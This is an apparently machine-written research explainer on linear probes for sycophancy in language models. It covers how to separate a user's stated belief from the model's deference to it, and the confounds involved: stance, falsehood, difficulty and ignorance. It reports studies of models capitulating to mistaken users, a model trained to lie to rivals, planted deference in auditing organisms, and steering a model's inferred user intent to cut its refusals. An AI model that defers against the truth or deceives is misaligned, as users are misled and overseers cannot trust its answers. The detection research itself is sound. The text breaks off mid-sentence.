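# Sycophancy probes that separate a user's stated belief from the model's deference to it

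## Stated beliefs, deference and linear probes

A language model is sycophantic when it gives an answer because the user favours it, instead of the answer it would otherwise give. Researchers try to detect sycophancy with probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the numbers a model computes while it processes text. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) by Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, a user writes "I believe 18 - 12 = 5" and asks what 18 - 12 is. Suppose one model answers 5 and another answers 6. Both have processed the user's claim, and the model that answers 6 may well add that the user is off by one, but only the model that answers 5 defers to the claim. A probe that responds to the presence of a mistaken user will score both exchanges highly, so using it to detect sycophancy would wrongly flag the model that answered 6.

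A probe might pick up two kinds of signal. A *stance signal* is information in the model's internals about what the user believes, regardless of how the model answers. A *deference signal* is information about whether the model will follow the user, beyond what the stance signal contains.

### Measuring deference

Let c be the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer. In the exchange above c is 5 and y* is 6. When y = c the model has agreed with the user, but agreement alone is weak evidence of anything. A model that is bad at subtraction might have answered 5 with no encouragement. What matters is how much the user's statement changed the answer:

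$$\text{deference} = P(y = c \mid \text{user states } c) - P(y = c \mid \text{user states nothing})$$

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so P here is the share of repeated runs that end in the answer c. In a made-up example, a model asked for 18 - 12 answers 5 in 2 of 100 runs when the user gives no opinion, and in 32 of 100 runs when the user claims the answer is 5. Deference is therefore 0.32 - 0.02 = 0.30. When the user correctly claims the answer is 6, the model agrees in 99 of 100 runs, but it also answers 6 in 97 of 100 runs when the user gives no opinion, so deference is only 0.02.

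Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, base their whole method on this counterfactual definition. They pair each question that contains a user's opinion with the same question without the opinion, and compare the two. For a finer measure than the answer itself, they use logits, the raw scores a model gives every candidate word before it picks one. They subtract the logit of the answer that doesn't suit the user from the logit of the answer that does. If this margin is larger with the opinion than without it, the model has moved toward the user, even if its final answer doesn't change.

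Questions of taste have no y*, which makes the comparison even more important. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, asked the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct about both sides of each topic. The model agreed 90% of the time with a user who preferred books to movies, but disagreed roughly as often with a user who preferred movies, so its agreement reflected a stable preference for books rather than deference. On tea and coffee, it agreed with whichever side the user took.

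Deference in this sense can be sensible, since a user who states the right answer to a question that is hard for the model has supplied some evidence. This is one reason experimenters favour false claims about questions the model answers correctly on its own. Vennemeyer and colleagues keep only items that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and sort its replies by whether they agree with the user and whether they are correct. This filter serves the same purpose as the second term in the formula, because if the model almost never gives the wrong answer on its own, nearly all of its agreement with the wrong answer is deference.

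*Capitulation* means abandoning an answer after the user objects without giving new evidence. The raw rate of changed answers is also misleading here, because models sometimes change their answers when merely asked again. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven commercial models, once with a line of pushback and once with that line deleted, and took the difference between the two rates of changed answers. On the longer arithmetic problems, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 changed its answer about 26% of the time without any pushback, by their weighted measure.

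On a set of short moral dilemmas, a fairly confident opposing opinion moved OpenAI's GPT-5 mini by 38 percentage points but did not move Anthropic's Opus 5. Sonnet 5 moved by 25.5 points overall, but by about 92 points on the ten dilemmas where its own repeated answers were most evenly split. Deference therefore depends on both the model and the question, and a useful deference signal has to track how it varies from question to question.

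### Reading activations

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of processing stages called *layers*. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. A token's place in the sequence is its *token position*, and each position has its own activations at every layer.

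Most probing work reads the *residual stream*, a running total kept at each position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel that every layer reads and adds to, so the activations at any depth are the original token plus everything the layers have written so far. Part of what a layer adds comes from *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Some such route has to bring the user's "5" from the middle of the prompt to the position where the model forms its answer. The rest comes from a feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately.

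A probe's task depends on the position it reads. It can only forecast the answer at the last token of the prompt, because no answer exists yet. By the end of the reply, the answer is already in the text, so a probe can succeed by recognising what the model has said.

A *linear probe* multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting chooses the weights so that the total predicts a label, such as "deferred" or "did not defer". A *difference-in-means direction* is cruder and needs no fitting. Its weights are the average activations of one group of examples minus the average activations of another.

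Suppose each activation contained two numbers instead of the thousands in a real one. If deferring examples average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 1), subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 7) then scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 7 = 5. The 7 doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average in that position.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a probe can have an AUROC of 1.0 on a new model and still put every one of that model's replies above an alarm threshold set on a different model.

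Probing only observes activations, so researchers test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour by changing the activations as the model runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to see whether the behaviour changes; adding the direction once turns (2.5, 7) into (4.5, 7). *Ablation* removes the component along the direction, leaving (0, 7), to see whether the behaviour depended on it. A related test, *activation patching*, copies activations from one run into another, for example from a prompt with the user's opinion into the matching neutral prompt.

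### Encoding a belief and acting on it

A probe that recovers the user's claim with perfect accuracy shows that the claim is available in the activations, but later layers may never use it. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing, and add that a probe may have detected something that only tends to occur with the property of interest. Belinkov's earlier review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses experiments in which researchers removed grammatical properties from a model's activations. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor predictor of how much the model's performance dropped when that property was removed.

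Probe accuracy can overstate or understate how much a model's answer depends on the activations being probed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) concerns image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little of the count from the positions that correspond to the objects, but patching those positions flipped the model's answer. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from the same positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

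*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split inside a single probe. The researchers instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, took a probe for truth in the model, and broke the activations into thousands of simpler components. Only about 12% of the components most aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing the overlapping components flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose components on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the first comparison probably overstates the difference. Still, much of what the probe read had little effect on the model's answers.

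Interventions are better evidence than probing, but they can also mislead. An ablation may change nothing because the model holds the same information elsewhere, and steering may work through a different mechanism from the one intended. Steering can also fail to change one behavior without affecting another, even when the activations distinguish them. Buchan found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct represented agreement that seemed sycophantic differently from agreement with plain facts, but a steering direction meant to reduce the sycophantic kind also made the model less willing to affirm that the Earth is round.

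A model can encode a concept without being disposed to act on it. It encodes a concept on a single prompt when its activations carry information about, for example, flattery, falsehood or a mistaken user. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, including untested ones. A model summarising a novel about a flattering courtier has to represent flattery, but it need not flatter anyone.

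Deception probes have already had this problem. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports testing them on harmless falsehoods told without intent to deceive: sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games, a medieval peasant's view of the world, and an actor rehearsing a deceitful line. The probes often fired anyway.

Similarly, a sycophancy probe may detect the user's mistaken belief rather than the model's deference to it. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) fitted a probe inside a reward model, the component that grades a language model's replies during training, and worried that it might be detecting agreement rather than sycophancy. To check, they looked at the scores of individual words in a sample answer and found that phrases such as "true to your values" scored as the least sycophantic. This offers some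 reassurance, but not much. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a stronger precaution by including honest agreement among the non-sycophantic training examples, so that a probe for agreement misclassifies them.

The first question is whether a separate deference signal exists. This can be tested using only prompts in which the user states a false belief. Because the user is mistaken in all of them, a probe that detects only mistaken users should score an AUROC of about 0.5 at separating the cases where the model follows the user from those where it does not. If another probe can separate them, the activations contain something besides the user's stance. The second question is whether that signal predicts answers on questions and in models that were not used to fit the probe.

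### Which model is under test

The answers may depend on whether the model is a *base model* or an *aligned model*. A base model has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to continue enormous amounts of text. An aligned model has also been trained as an assistant, typically on example conversations and then on people's preferences between replies. A model is called aligned if it has had this further training, whether or not it behaves as intended.

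The evidence is mixed on whether base models are sycophantic. If they were not, they would make a natural control. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that an early study found sycophancy in pretrained models, but a later check on OpenAI's base models did not reproduce it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B followed a misleading cue on 81% of questions it could otherwise answer, compared with 58% for the aligned version.

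A *model organism* is a model that researchers have fine-tuned to have a known behaviour, so that they can check whether detection methods find it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a collection of them for comparing auditing tools. One is trained to defer to users, agreeing with them even when they make mistakes, including serious ones. The *clean model* is the comparison model without the planted behaviour.

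Both labels need to be checked. Before using the AuditBench collection, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required each organism to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it. Each organism also had to show the behaviour more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven of the thirteen organisms met both criteria.

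An ordinary assistant is rarely a clean model, meaning one free of sycophancy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran eight current assistants through 390 conversations in which a simulated user pressured them over several turns. Failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers chose the scenarios partly for difficulty, so everyday rates are presumably lower. The rates also depended on the instructions. A system prompt that put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27% to 3%, with no change to the model's weights.

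When a sycophancy probe fires on a clean model, it may be detecting only the user's stated belief, which is a false positive, or the model may already be deferring to the user. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the clean model's own deference on the same prompts and under the same instructions.

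## How models encode what the user believes

A model that answers 6 when the user insists on 5 has still processed the user's answer, so its activations should contain a signal of the user's stance even if the model never defers. Most of the evidence for such signals comes from research on other questions, such as how to find out what a model knows or whether it can follow a story about a mistaken character. These experiments show that a model's activations encode other people's opinions, but they provide much less evidence about whether the model defers to those opinions.

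### A search for truth that found an opinion

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) is a way of fitting a probe for truth without using labels for which answers are correct. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that CCS can easily find something other than truth.

CCS uses *contrast pairs*. The researcher takes a question, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, and makes two copies of the text, one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". The model processes both copies without answering the question, and the researcher records its activations at the end of each. The researcher then subtracts the average activations for all the "positive" copies from those for each "positive" copy, and does the same for the "negative" copies, so that the probe doesn't simply detect the last word.

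The probe p turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. For a pair x⁺ and x⁻, CCS looks for weights that make this quantity small:

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to both. Neither term refers to truth, so a probe can make both zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the review, such as whether somebody mentioned in the prompt liked the film. If h is that property, coded as 1 or 0, the probe does this by setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

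Farquhar and colleagues used a prompt that introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and added that "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." After each review, they inserted a line stating that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. A probe that perfectly recovers Alice's opinion should therefore classify the sentiment of only about 50% of the reviews correctly.

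When the prompt left out Alice's opinion, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods classified the reviews' sentiment well in DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B. When it included her opinion, they predicted that accurately but not the review's sentiment. Random words had a similar effect. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, while many of the CCS probes identified the added word 100% of the time.

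The model's activations still encoded each review's actual sentiment, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. In a plot of the main directions of variation, the activations formed two groups according to her opinion, and each group split again by sentiment. A probe fitted on the correct labels also still worked well. In Google's original T5 model, one mention of Alice's opinion was enough for the probes to track it. The opinion was less prominent in an instruction-tuned version of T5, where she had to repeat it several times.

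A more mundane explanation, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, is that a feature for "these two words are the same" is enough to recover Alice's opinion every time, without any representation of Alice or of belief. Both copies in a pair contain the same opinion, so a feature that registers only that opinion has the same value in both and can't distinguish them. But the copies differ in whether the last word matches her opinion. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the copy ending in "positive" matches, and if she thinks it is negative, the other copy does.

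The experiment also doesn't measure deference, because the researchers compared the probes with Alice's opinion and the correct label, but not with the model's own answer. A model continuing a text in which everyone copies Alice might well copy her too.

### Removing the opinion

If a stated opinion makes the truth hard for a probe to detect, one remedy is to remove the opinion's effect from the activations before fitting the probe. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) averages the two activations in each contrast pair. The average keeps what the two copies of the prompt share, including Alice's opinion, and should lose what distinguishes them, including which copy is true. The method then clusters the prompts by these averages and standardises the activations within each cluster, which largely removes the difference between prompts where Alice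 is positive and prompts where she is negative.

On the open model Mistral-7B, with Alice's opinion in the prompt, this raised the average accuracy of CCS on the reviews from 0.56 to 0.77. A probe fitted on the correct labels reached 0.85. The accuracy of a simpler method, which classifies pairs along their direction of greatest variation, rose only from 0.68 to 0.69.

Laurito and colleagues also found that CCS probes picked up Alice's opinion less often than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral-7B, CCS was close to guessing before the fix, but only a few of its probes had picked up her opinion. This happened more often in the other models tested.

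Cluster normalisation removes an opinion that divides the prompts into groups, but it can't separate the model's knowledge from beliefs the model attributes to someone it is imitating. On a set of tricky true-or-false claims, contrast-consistent search (CCS) with cluster normalisation had an accuracy of 0.65 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with a prompt asking for the answers of a careful Professor Smith. The figures without normalisation were almost identical.

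### Beliefs that the text never states

Alice's opinion appears in the prompt word for word. A harder test uses beliefs that the model has to infer. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) does this with short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story and misses it in the other.

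After each story, the researchers added a statement, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk, and labelled it both by the facts and by what Noor believes. If Noor missed the swap, the statement is false but Noor believes it. The story never says what Noor believes, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a stated opinion. It needs activations that combine what happened with what Noor saw.

Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate probe to every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes on many heads could decode the facts. Most probes did no better than chance at decoding the character's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads encoded both, so a single probe could detect whether the character was mistaken. This is much stronger evidence than the Alice example that a model can encode a false belief alongside the truth.

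They then steered Mistral-7B-Instruct while it answered questions about what the characters believed. Without steering, it got 33% of the questions about mistaken characters right. When it was steered along the direction for the character's belief, accuracy was 30%, no better than with a random direction. Steering against the direction for the facts raised accuracy to 49%. Steering along a direction fitted to the combination "the character believes this, and it is false" raised it to 66%, but accuracy on characters with true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. So the direction that best decoded the character's belief had almost no effect by itself, perhaps because the signal for the facts was stronger.

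The gain was less convincing in a second model, DeepSeek-7B. The combined direction raised accuracy on mistaken characters from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories where the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering may have pushed the model toward one kind of answer without making it better at tracking who saw what.

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that representations of belief improve with model size and fine-tuning, but that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can weaken them. A model that correctly reports Noor's false belief about the milk is not deferring to Noor, because the question was what Noor believes.

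### What a model infers about its user

Unlike Alice and Noor, the user is someone the model is supposed to help, so the model's representation of the user has an obvious way to affect its behaviour. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracted this representation from three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It covered 13 attributes, including gender, income, political orientation, trust in AI, whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial, and whether the user wants the truth, confirmation or help persuading someone. None of these is an opinion about the answer to a question, so they are not strictly stance signals.

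The method uses the model's own guesses as labels. After a conversation, the researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it gives each option. A guess might affect the model's behaviour even if it is wrong about the real user.

They then run a second copy of the model that gets the question without the conversation. A matrix A compresses the first copy's activation at the end of the conversation, h, into a vector v of 128 numbers. A matrix B expands v again and adds it to the second copy's activation, h′:

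$$v = Ah, \qquad h'_{\text{new}} = h' + Bv$$

Training adjusts only A and B, until the second copy's answers match the first copy's guesses. All the second copy's information about the user must pass through those 128 numbers. To change a belief, for example from low income to high income, the researchers subtract the average v for low-income users from the average v for high-income users, rescale the difference, and add it through B.

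For reading, the compression made little difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the 128 numbers scored 0.67 on F1, a measure of accuracy that gave every category equal weight here, against 0.70 for probes on the full activations. For writing, it made a large one:

| Model | Answers flipped by editing v | By steering the full activations | By a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
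| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The full activations were slightly better for decoding the user's attributes but much worse for changing them, so the best place to decode an attribute is not necessarily the best place to change it. The edits were also not very precise. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing one attribute flipped the model's answers about the other attributes 37% of the time on average.

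Holmov and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% of the same requests when they shifted the user's inferred intent from adversarial to benign. Shifts of the same size in random directions lowered refusals to 87%, as did changing the user's inferred gender, so about 25 points of the 36-point drop go beyond general disruption. It is harder to tell which belief was responsible, because the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational style were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction.

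So a model's representation of its user can change its behavior. Refusal rates can't show whether a similar edit would make the model agree with a mistaken user.

### Words, stance and attribution

A probe that scores well at detecting a user's opinion might be reading the words that express it, the position that somebody holds, or the fact that this particular user holds it. Ordinary test prompts can't tell these apart, because the words, the position and the user all occur together. Changing one at a time can. Here is how three idealised probes for the belief that 18 − 12 = 5 would respond to some made-up prompts:

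| Prompt | Detects the words | Detects the stance | Detects the user's stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe 18 - 12 = 5." | yes | yes | yes |
| "I'd say the answer is one less than six." | no | yes | yes |
| "My sister believes 18 - 12 = 5, but I don't." | yes | yes | no |
| "I have 5 cats. What is 18 - 12?" | yes | no | no |

The banana and shed experiment shows how well a probe can do on words alone. Matching words would explain the result for Alice's stated opinion, but a simple search for words that state an opinion wouldn't explain the result for Noor's story, which contains none.

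Holmov and colleagues put short user declarations, such as "I don't have much money", in front of unrelated tasks and fitted probes to the resulting activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, these probes scored 0.99 on new prompts of the same type but only 0.43 when predicting the model's guesses about users in natural conversations, where chance was about 0.34. Probes fitted on natural conversations scored 0.70 on such conversations and 0.72 on the declarations. Most sycophancy experiments use declarations ("I believe the answer is..."), so a near-perfect stance probe from such an experiment may be useless on users who only hint at their view.

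Changing the wording can also change the probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied difference-in-means directions for whether a model registers that it is being tested. Two directions built from different tasks with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but with different wordings the similarity was only 0.37. The wording also determined whether larger models appeared to score higher or lower. Stance probes may not be this sensitive to wording, but a probe fitted on one phrase is poor evidence for an abstract stance and a poor basis for comparing two models.

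There is some evidence for a representation that survives paraphrase. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and had them complete a sentence about Anna's belief or about the facts. They then searched for small sets of directions that controlled the answer when copied from one prompt into another.

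One set of directions in the activations encoded the colour without marking it as a belief. Directions fitted to change the model's answer about Anna's belief also changed its answer about reality, about 90% as effectively. A different set, at the end of the question, determined whether the model answered with the true colour or the one Anna believed. Copying the activations along these directions from a prompt about another object switched the model's answer from the true colour to the one Anna believed, never to the colour in the other prompt. Removing these directions from OLMo-2-7B cut its correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero.

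Steele and colleagues used sentences with "believes" to fit the directions that select Anna's belief, and the same directions also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". They checked this only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it suggests that a model may store what someone believes separately from the information that it is a belief. If so, a probe placed on the user's "5" might read the value perfectly and still miss the part of the computation that determines whether the model uses it.

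But Anna is a character, and the contrast is between her belief and reality. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on attribution to the user. It compares opinions introduced with "I believe" and "they believe". The two phrasings produced distinct clusters in the late layers of a Llama model, and the first-person version led to more sycophantic answers. The clusters alone could reflect the pronoun. The change in answers shows that the phrasing affects the model's behaviour, but not that it does so through a representation of who holds the opinion.

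A cleaner test would compare "I say 5 and my sister says 6" with "I say 6 and my sister says 5", which swaps who holds each opinion. Both sentences use the same words, so a probe for the user's belief has to score them differently. Repeating the test in several phrasings would also check the other two readings.

### What a high score implies

A high-scoring stance probe that also passes the tests above detects what this user believes. Like any probe, it doesn't show that the model shares the belief or will act on it. Even base models encode some information about an answer the user suggests, and a probe can detect pushback perfectly without showing whether the model gives in.

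Decoding a model's belief about the user may not help explain choices that are supposed to depend on that belief. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), models recommended flights after learning about a user's preferences over several rounds. Probes could be fitted to the inferred preferences, but variation in the decoded belief did not significantly predict variation in the models' choices, so the probes couldn't establish whether the belief was involved in those choices.

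A stance probe can nevertheless look like a good sycophancy detector if the test set is badly chosen. Suppose it contains 100 prompts with a mistaken user and 100 neutral prompts, and the model defers on 30 of the prompts with a mistaken user. A probe that detects only mistaken users gives those 100 prompts the same high score and the neutral prompts the same low score. Of the 170 cases without deference, it ranks the 100 neutral ones correctly below the deferring cases and ties on the other 70. Ties count as half, so

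$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{100 + 0.5 \times 70}{170} \approx 0.79$$

If the model defers on 90 of the 100 prompts instead, the same probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95. Without the neutral prompts, its AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases.

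## Building comparisons that isolate deference

Dropping the neutral prompts stops a probe from scoring well just by detecting that the user is mistaken, but the probe can still use which answer the user prefers. Suppose every question has two options, A and B, and the model defers more often to users who favour B. A probe fitted to detect deference will then partly learn to detect users who favour B.

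### A deference probe that mostly measures stance

In this made-up example, each activation contains two numbers. The user's stance, s, is +1 if the user favours B and −1 if the user favours A. Deference, d, is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it resists. Each signal has its own axis, so a probe that reads d and ignores s can detect deference perfectly.

In the training data, the user favours B in 80% of the deferring cases and 20% of the resisting cases. The average of s is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 among the deferring cases and −0.6 among the resisting ones. The difference in means is

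$$(0.6,\ 1) - (-0.6,\ 0) = (1.2,\ 1.0)$$

Changing the user's preference from A to B raises the score by 2.4, while changing the model from resisting to deferring raises it by 1.0, so this direction mostly measures the user's preference. A natural alarm threshold is 0.5, the score at the midpoint between the two group averages, (0, 0.5).

| User favours | Model | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
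| B | defers | 2.2 | yes |
| B | resists | 1.2 | yes, wrongly |
| A | defers | −0.2 | no, wrongly |
| A | resists | −1.2 | no |

A model that never defers scores 1.2 whenever the user favours B, so the probe flags it. The usual evaluation would miss this problem, because the probe has an AUROC of 0.96 on new data with the same 80/20 mix. If the mix is reversed, so that the model defers mostly to users who favour A, the AUROC falls to 0.36.

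Balancing the users' stances fixes this. If the user favours B in half of the cases in each group, s averages zero in both groups and the difference in means becomes (0, 1). The clean model then scores 0 whatever the user thinks. With unbalanced data, a researcher can calculate the difference separately for users who favour A and users who favour B, then average the two. Buchan asks about both sides of each topic, which supplies cases of both kinds.

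A fitted linear probe would do better than a difference in means here, because d predicts the labels perfectly. Real deference signals are noisier than d. Stance alone correctly predicts 80% of these training labels, so a fitted probe would also use stance as soon as d became unreliable.

Balancing only helps with a confound that the researcher has thought of, and stance is one of several:

| Deference may coincide with | The probe may detect | Control |
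|---|---|---|
| one of the options | the user's stance | balance stance within each group |
| false claims | falsehood | let users be right half the time |
| hard questions | difficulty | compare runs of the same question; ask it without an opinion |
| gaps in knowledge | ignorance | test the model's knowledge first |
| any claim in the prompt | acceptance of claims in general | attribute the same claim to a third party |
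| a prompt template | the template | change one feature at a time |
| phrases in the reply | those phrases | read the activations before the reply |

### Users who are always wrong

Experimenters have good reasons to use mistaken users. But if every user is mistaken and each question has two options, the model gives a false answer exactly when it follows the user. A probe for deference and a probe for false answers would then receive identical labels.

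*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds its sycophancy examples from pairs of statements about the same fact, one true and one false. The assistant agrees with the user in both cases, and the example counts as sycophantic if the claim is false. The researchers keep only facts that a model judges correctly, which reduces the risk of mistaking ignorance for sycophancy. But a probe that detected only whether the claim was false would still label every example correctly.

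*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this situation *perfect aliasing* and shows its effects with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the speaker is either an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be measuring either. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so if the probe has an AUROC of a for the truth, it must have an AUROC of 1 − a for the required answer.

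Jayabahu used rewards to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals on every test trial. A probe fitted on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, which means its ranking was almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score isn't evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

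The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain. And because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a copy of it, so the experiment shows only that the truth was still available. Aliased labels don't determine what the probe learns, so they don't always produce a backwards probe. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth.

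Sycophancy datasets can separate agreement from falsehood by making the user right in half the examples. Agreement then produces both true and false answers, so a probe that detects false answers can no longer be mistaken for one that detects agreement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, similarly recommends varying the user's position and measuring agreement and correctness separately.

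A model that agrees with a correct user may still be deferring. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students asking a model about test questions and found that correct suggestions nearly always raised the model's accuracy, while wrong ones lowered it. Cases where the user is right are good negative examples only if the model would have given the same answer without the user's suggestion.

### Difficult questions and unknown answers

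Some questions produce more deference than others, and a probe can learn to recognise those questions. In haliseker's *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, two small reasoning models answered 52 moral dilemmas, and the user then took the opposite side. A probe predicted which answers would flip with an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.783 for a prediction based only on which dilemma the model was answering.

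To control for differences between dilemmas, haliseker subtracted each dilemma's average activation from that dilemma's activations, and a linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.54. A non-linear probe reached 0.672 on new dilemmas, so some signal may remain. The models flipped most on dilemmas where they already wavered without pressure.

Activations contain plenty of information about difficulty, which a deference probe could use to do well. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) applied linear probes to several models' activations just before the models answered competition maths problems. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard human students found the problems, and 0.40 to 0.64 with how often the models themselves succeeded.

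Subtracting each question's average is a strict control for difficulty, but it can remove too much. If some questions produce more deference through the process the probe is meant to detect, the subtraction removes that difference as well. An AUROC near 0.5 afterwards means the probe can't distinguish between runs of the same question, though it may still identify which questions are more likely to produce deference.

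A less drastic option is to ask the question with and without the user's opinion and measure how far the opinion narrows the model's lead for its own answer, as Hassani and colleagues do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* calls this lost lead the *push*. The model can flip to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its original lead. Suppose one question has a lead of 0.5 and a push of 1, and another has a lead of 3 and a push of 2. Only the first answer flips, even though the push is twice as large on the second question. A probe fitted to predict flips would partly learn to detect small leads, so the push is a better target.

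The jump that Huang and Zhang found in Sonnet 5 on closely split dilemmas was part of a wider pattern. Across ten models, the same opposing opinion's effect was about 40 percentage points larger where a model's own answers were split than where they all agreed. They also replayed conversations in which the model's earlier answer was one it seldom gives. Most models then tended to return to their usual answer, almost regardless of what the user said, and these returns would be counted as capitulation in a simple tally of changed answers.

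A model may also agree with a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models logic puzzles and had a user insist on a wrong answer for three turns. Each puzzle appeared in thirteen conversations with different kinds of pressure. To decide whether a model could solve the puzzle in a given conversation, they used its opening answers from the other twelve, so the same reply never served as both the knowledge test and the outcome.

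On the puzzles where the wrong answer was hardest to refute, models conceded in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) about puzzles they solved reliably and in 114 of 321 (35.5%) about puzzles they could not solve. Given these counts, a probe that detected only whether the model could solve the puzzle would predict concessions with an AUROC of about 0.75.

Yang and colleagues use "deference" only for concessions on puzzles the model can't solve. Under the definition used so far, concessions on solvable puzzles also count, as long as the user's statement caused the change, but only these give up an answer the model could have worked out. The study had no matching conversations without pressure, so some of the concessions on unsolvable puzzles may be guesses that would have changed anyway. Two of the models also tried the puzzles with maximum reasoning, and they solved nearly all of them and never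 conceded.

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models' certainty instead of their knowledge. They sampled each model's answer 50 or 100 times, then had the user suggest a different option. On economics questions, models switched 10.1% of the time on average when all their sampled answers had agreed, and 37.6% when they had not. But on medical diagnosis, they switched 29.0% of the time even when all the samples had agreed.

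That is much higher than the 3.5% for solvable puzzles, perhaps partly because Guo and colleagues didn't require the original answer to be correct. Under their criterion, a model that gives the same wrong diagnosis 100 times counts as certain. A filter for a deference experiment should require answers to be correct and consistent.

### The user or any source

A model may accept a user's claim because it tends to accept claims in its prompt, whoever makes them. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates this tendency from deference to the user by comparing the model's estimates of the probability of an outcome, such as a negotiation ending in a deal, under three conditions. In the first, the prompt includes no one's opinion. In the second, a named third party believes the outcome will happen, and in the third, the user believes it will.

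They measure each change in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. The part of the shift specific to the user is

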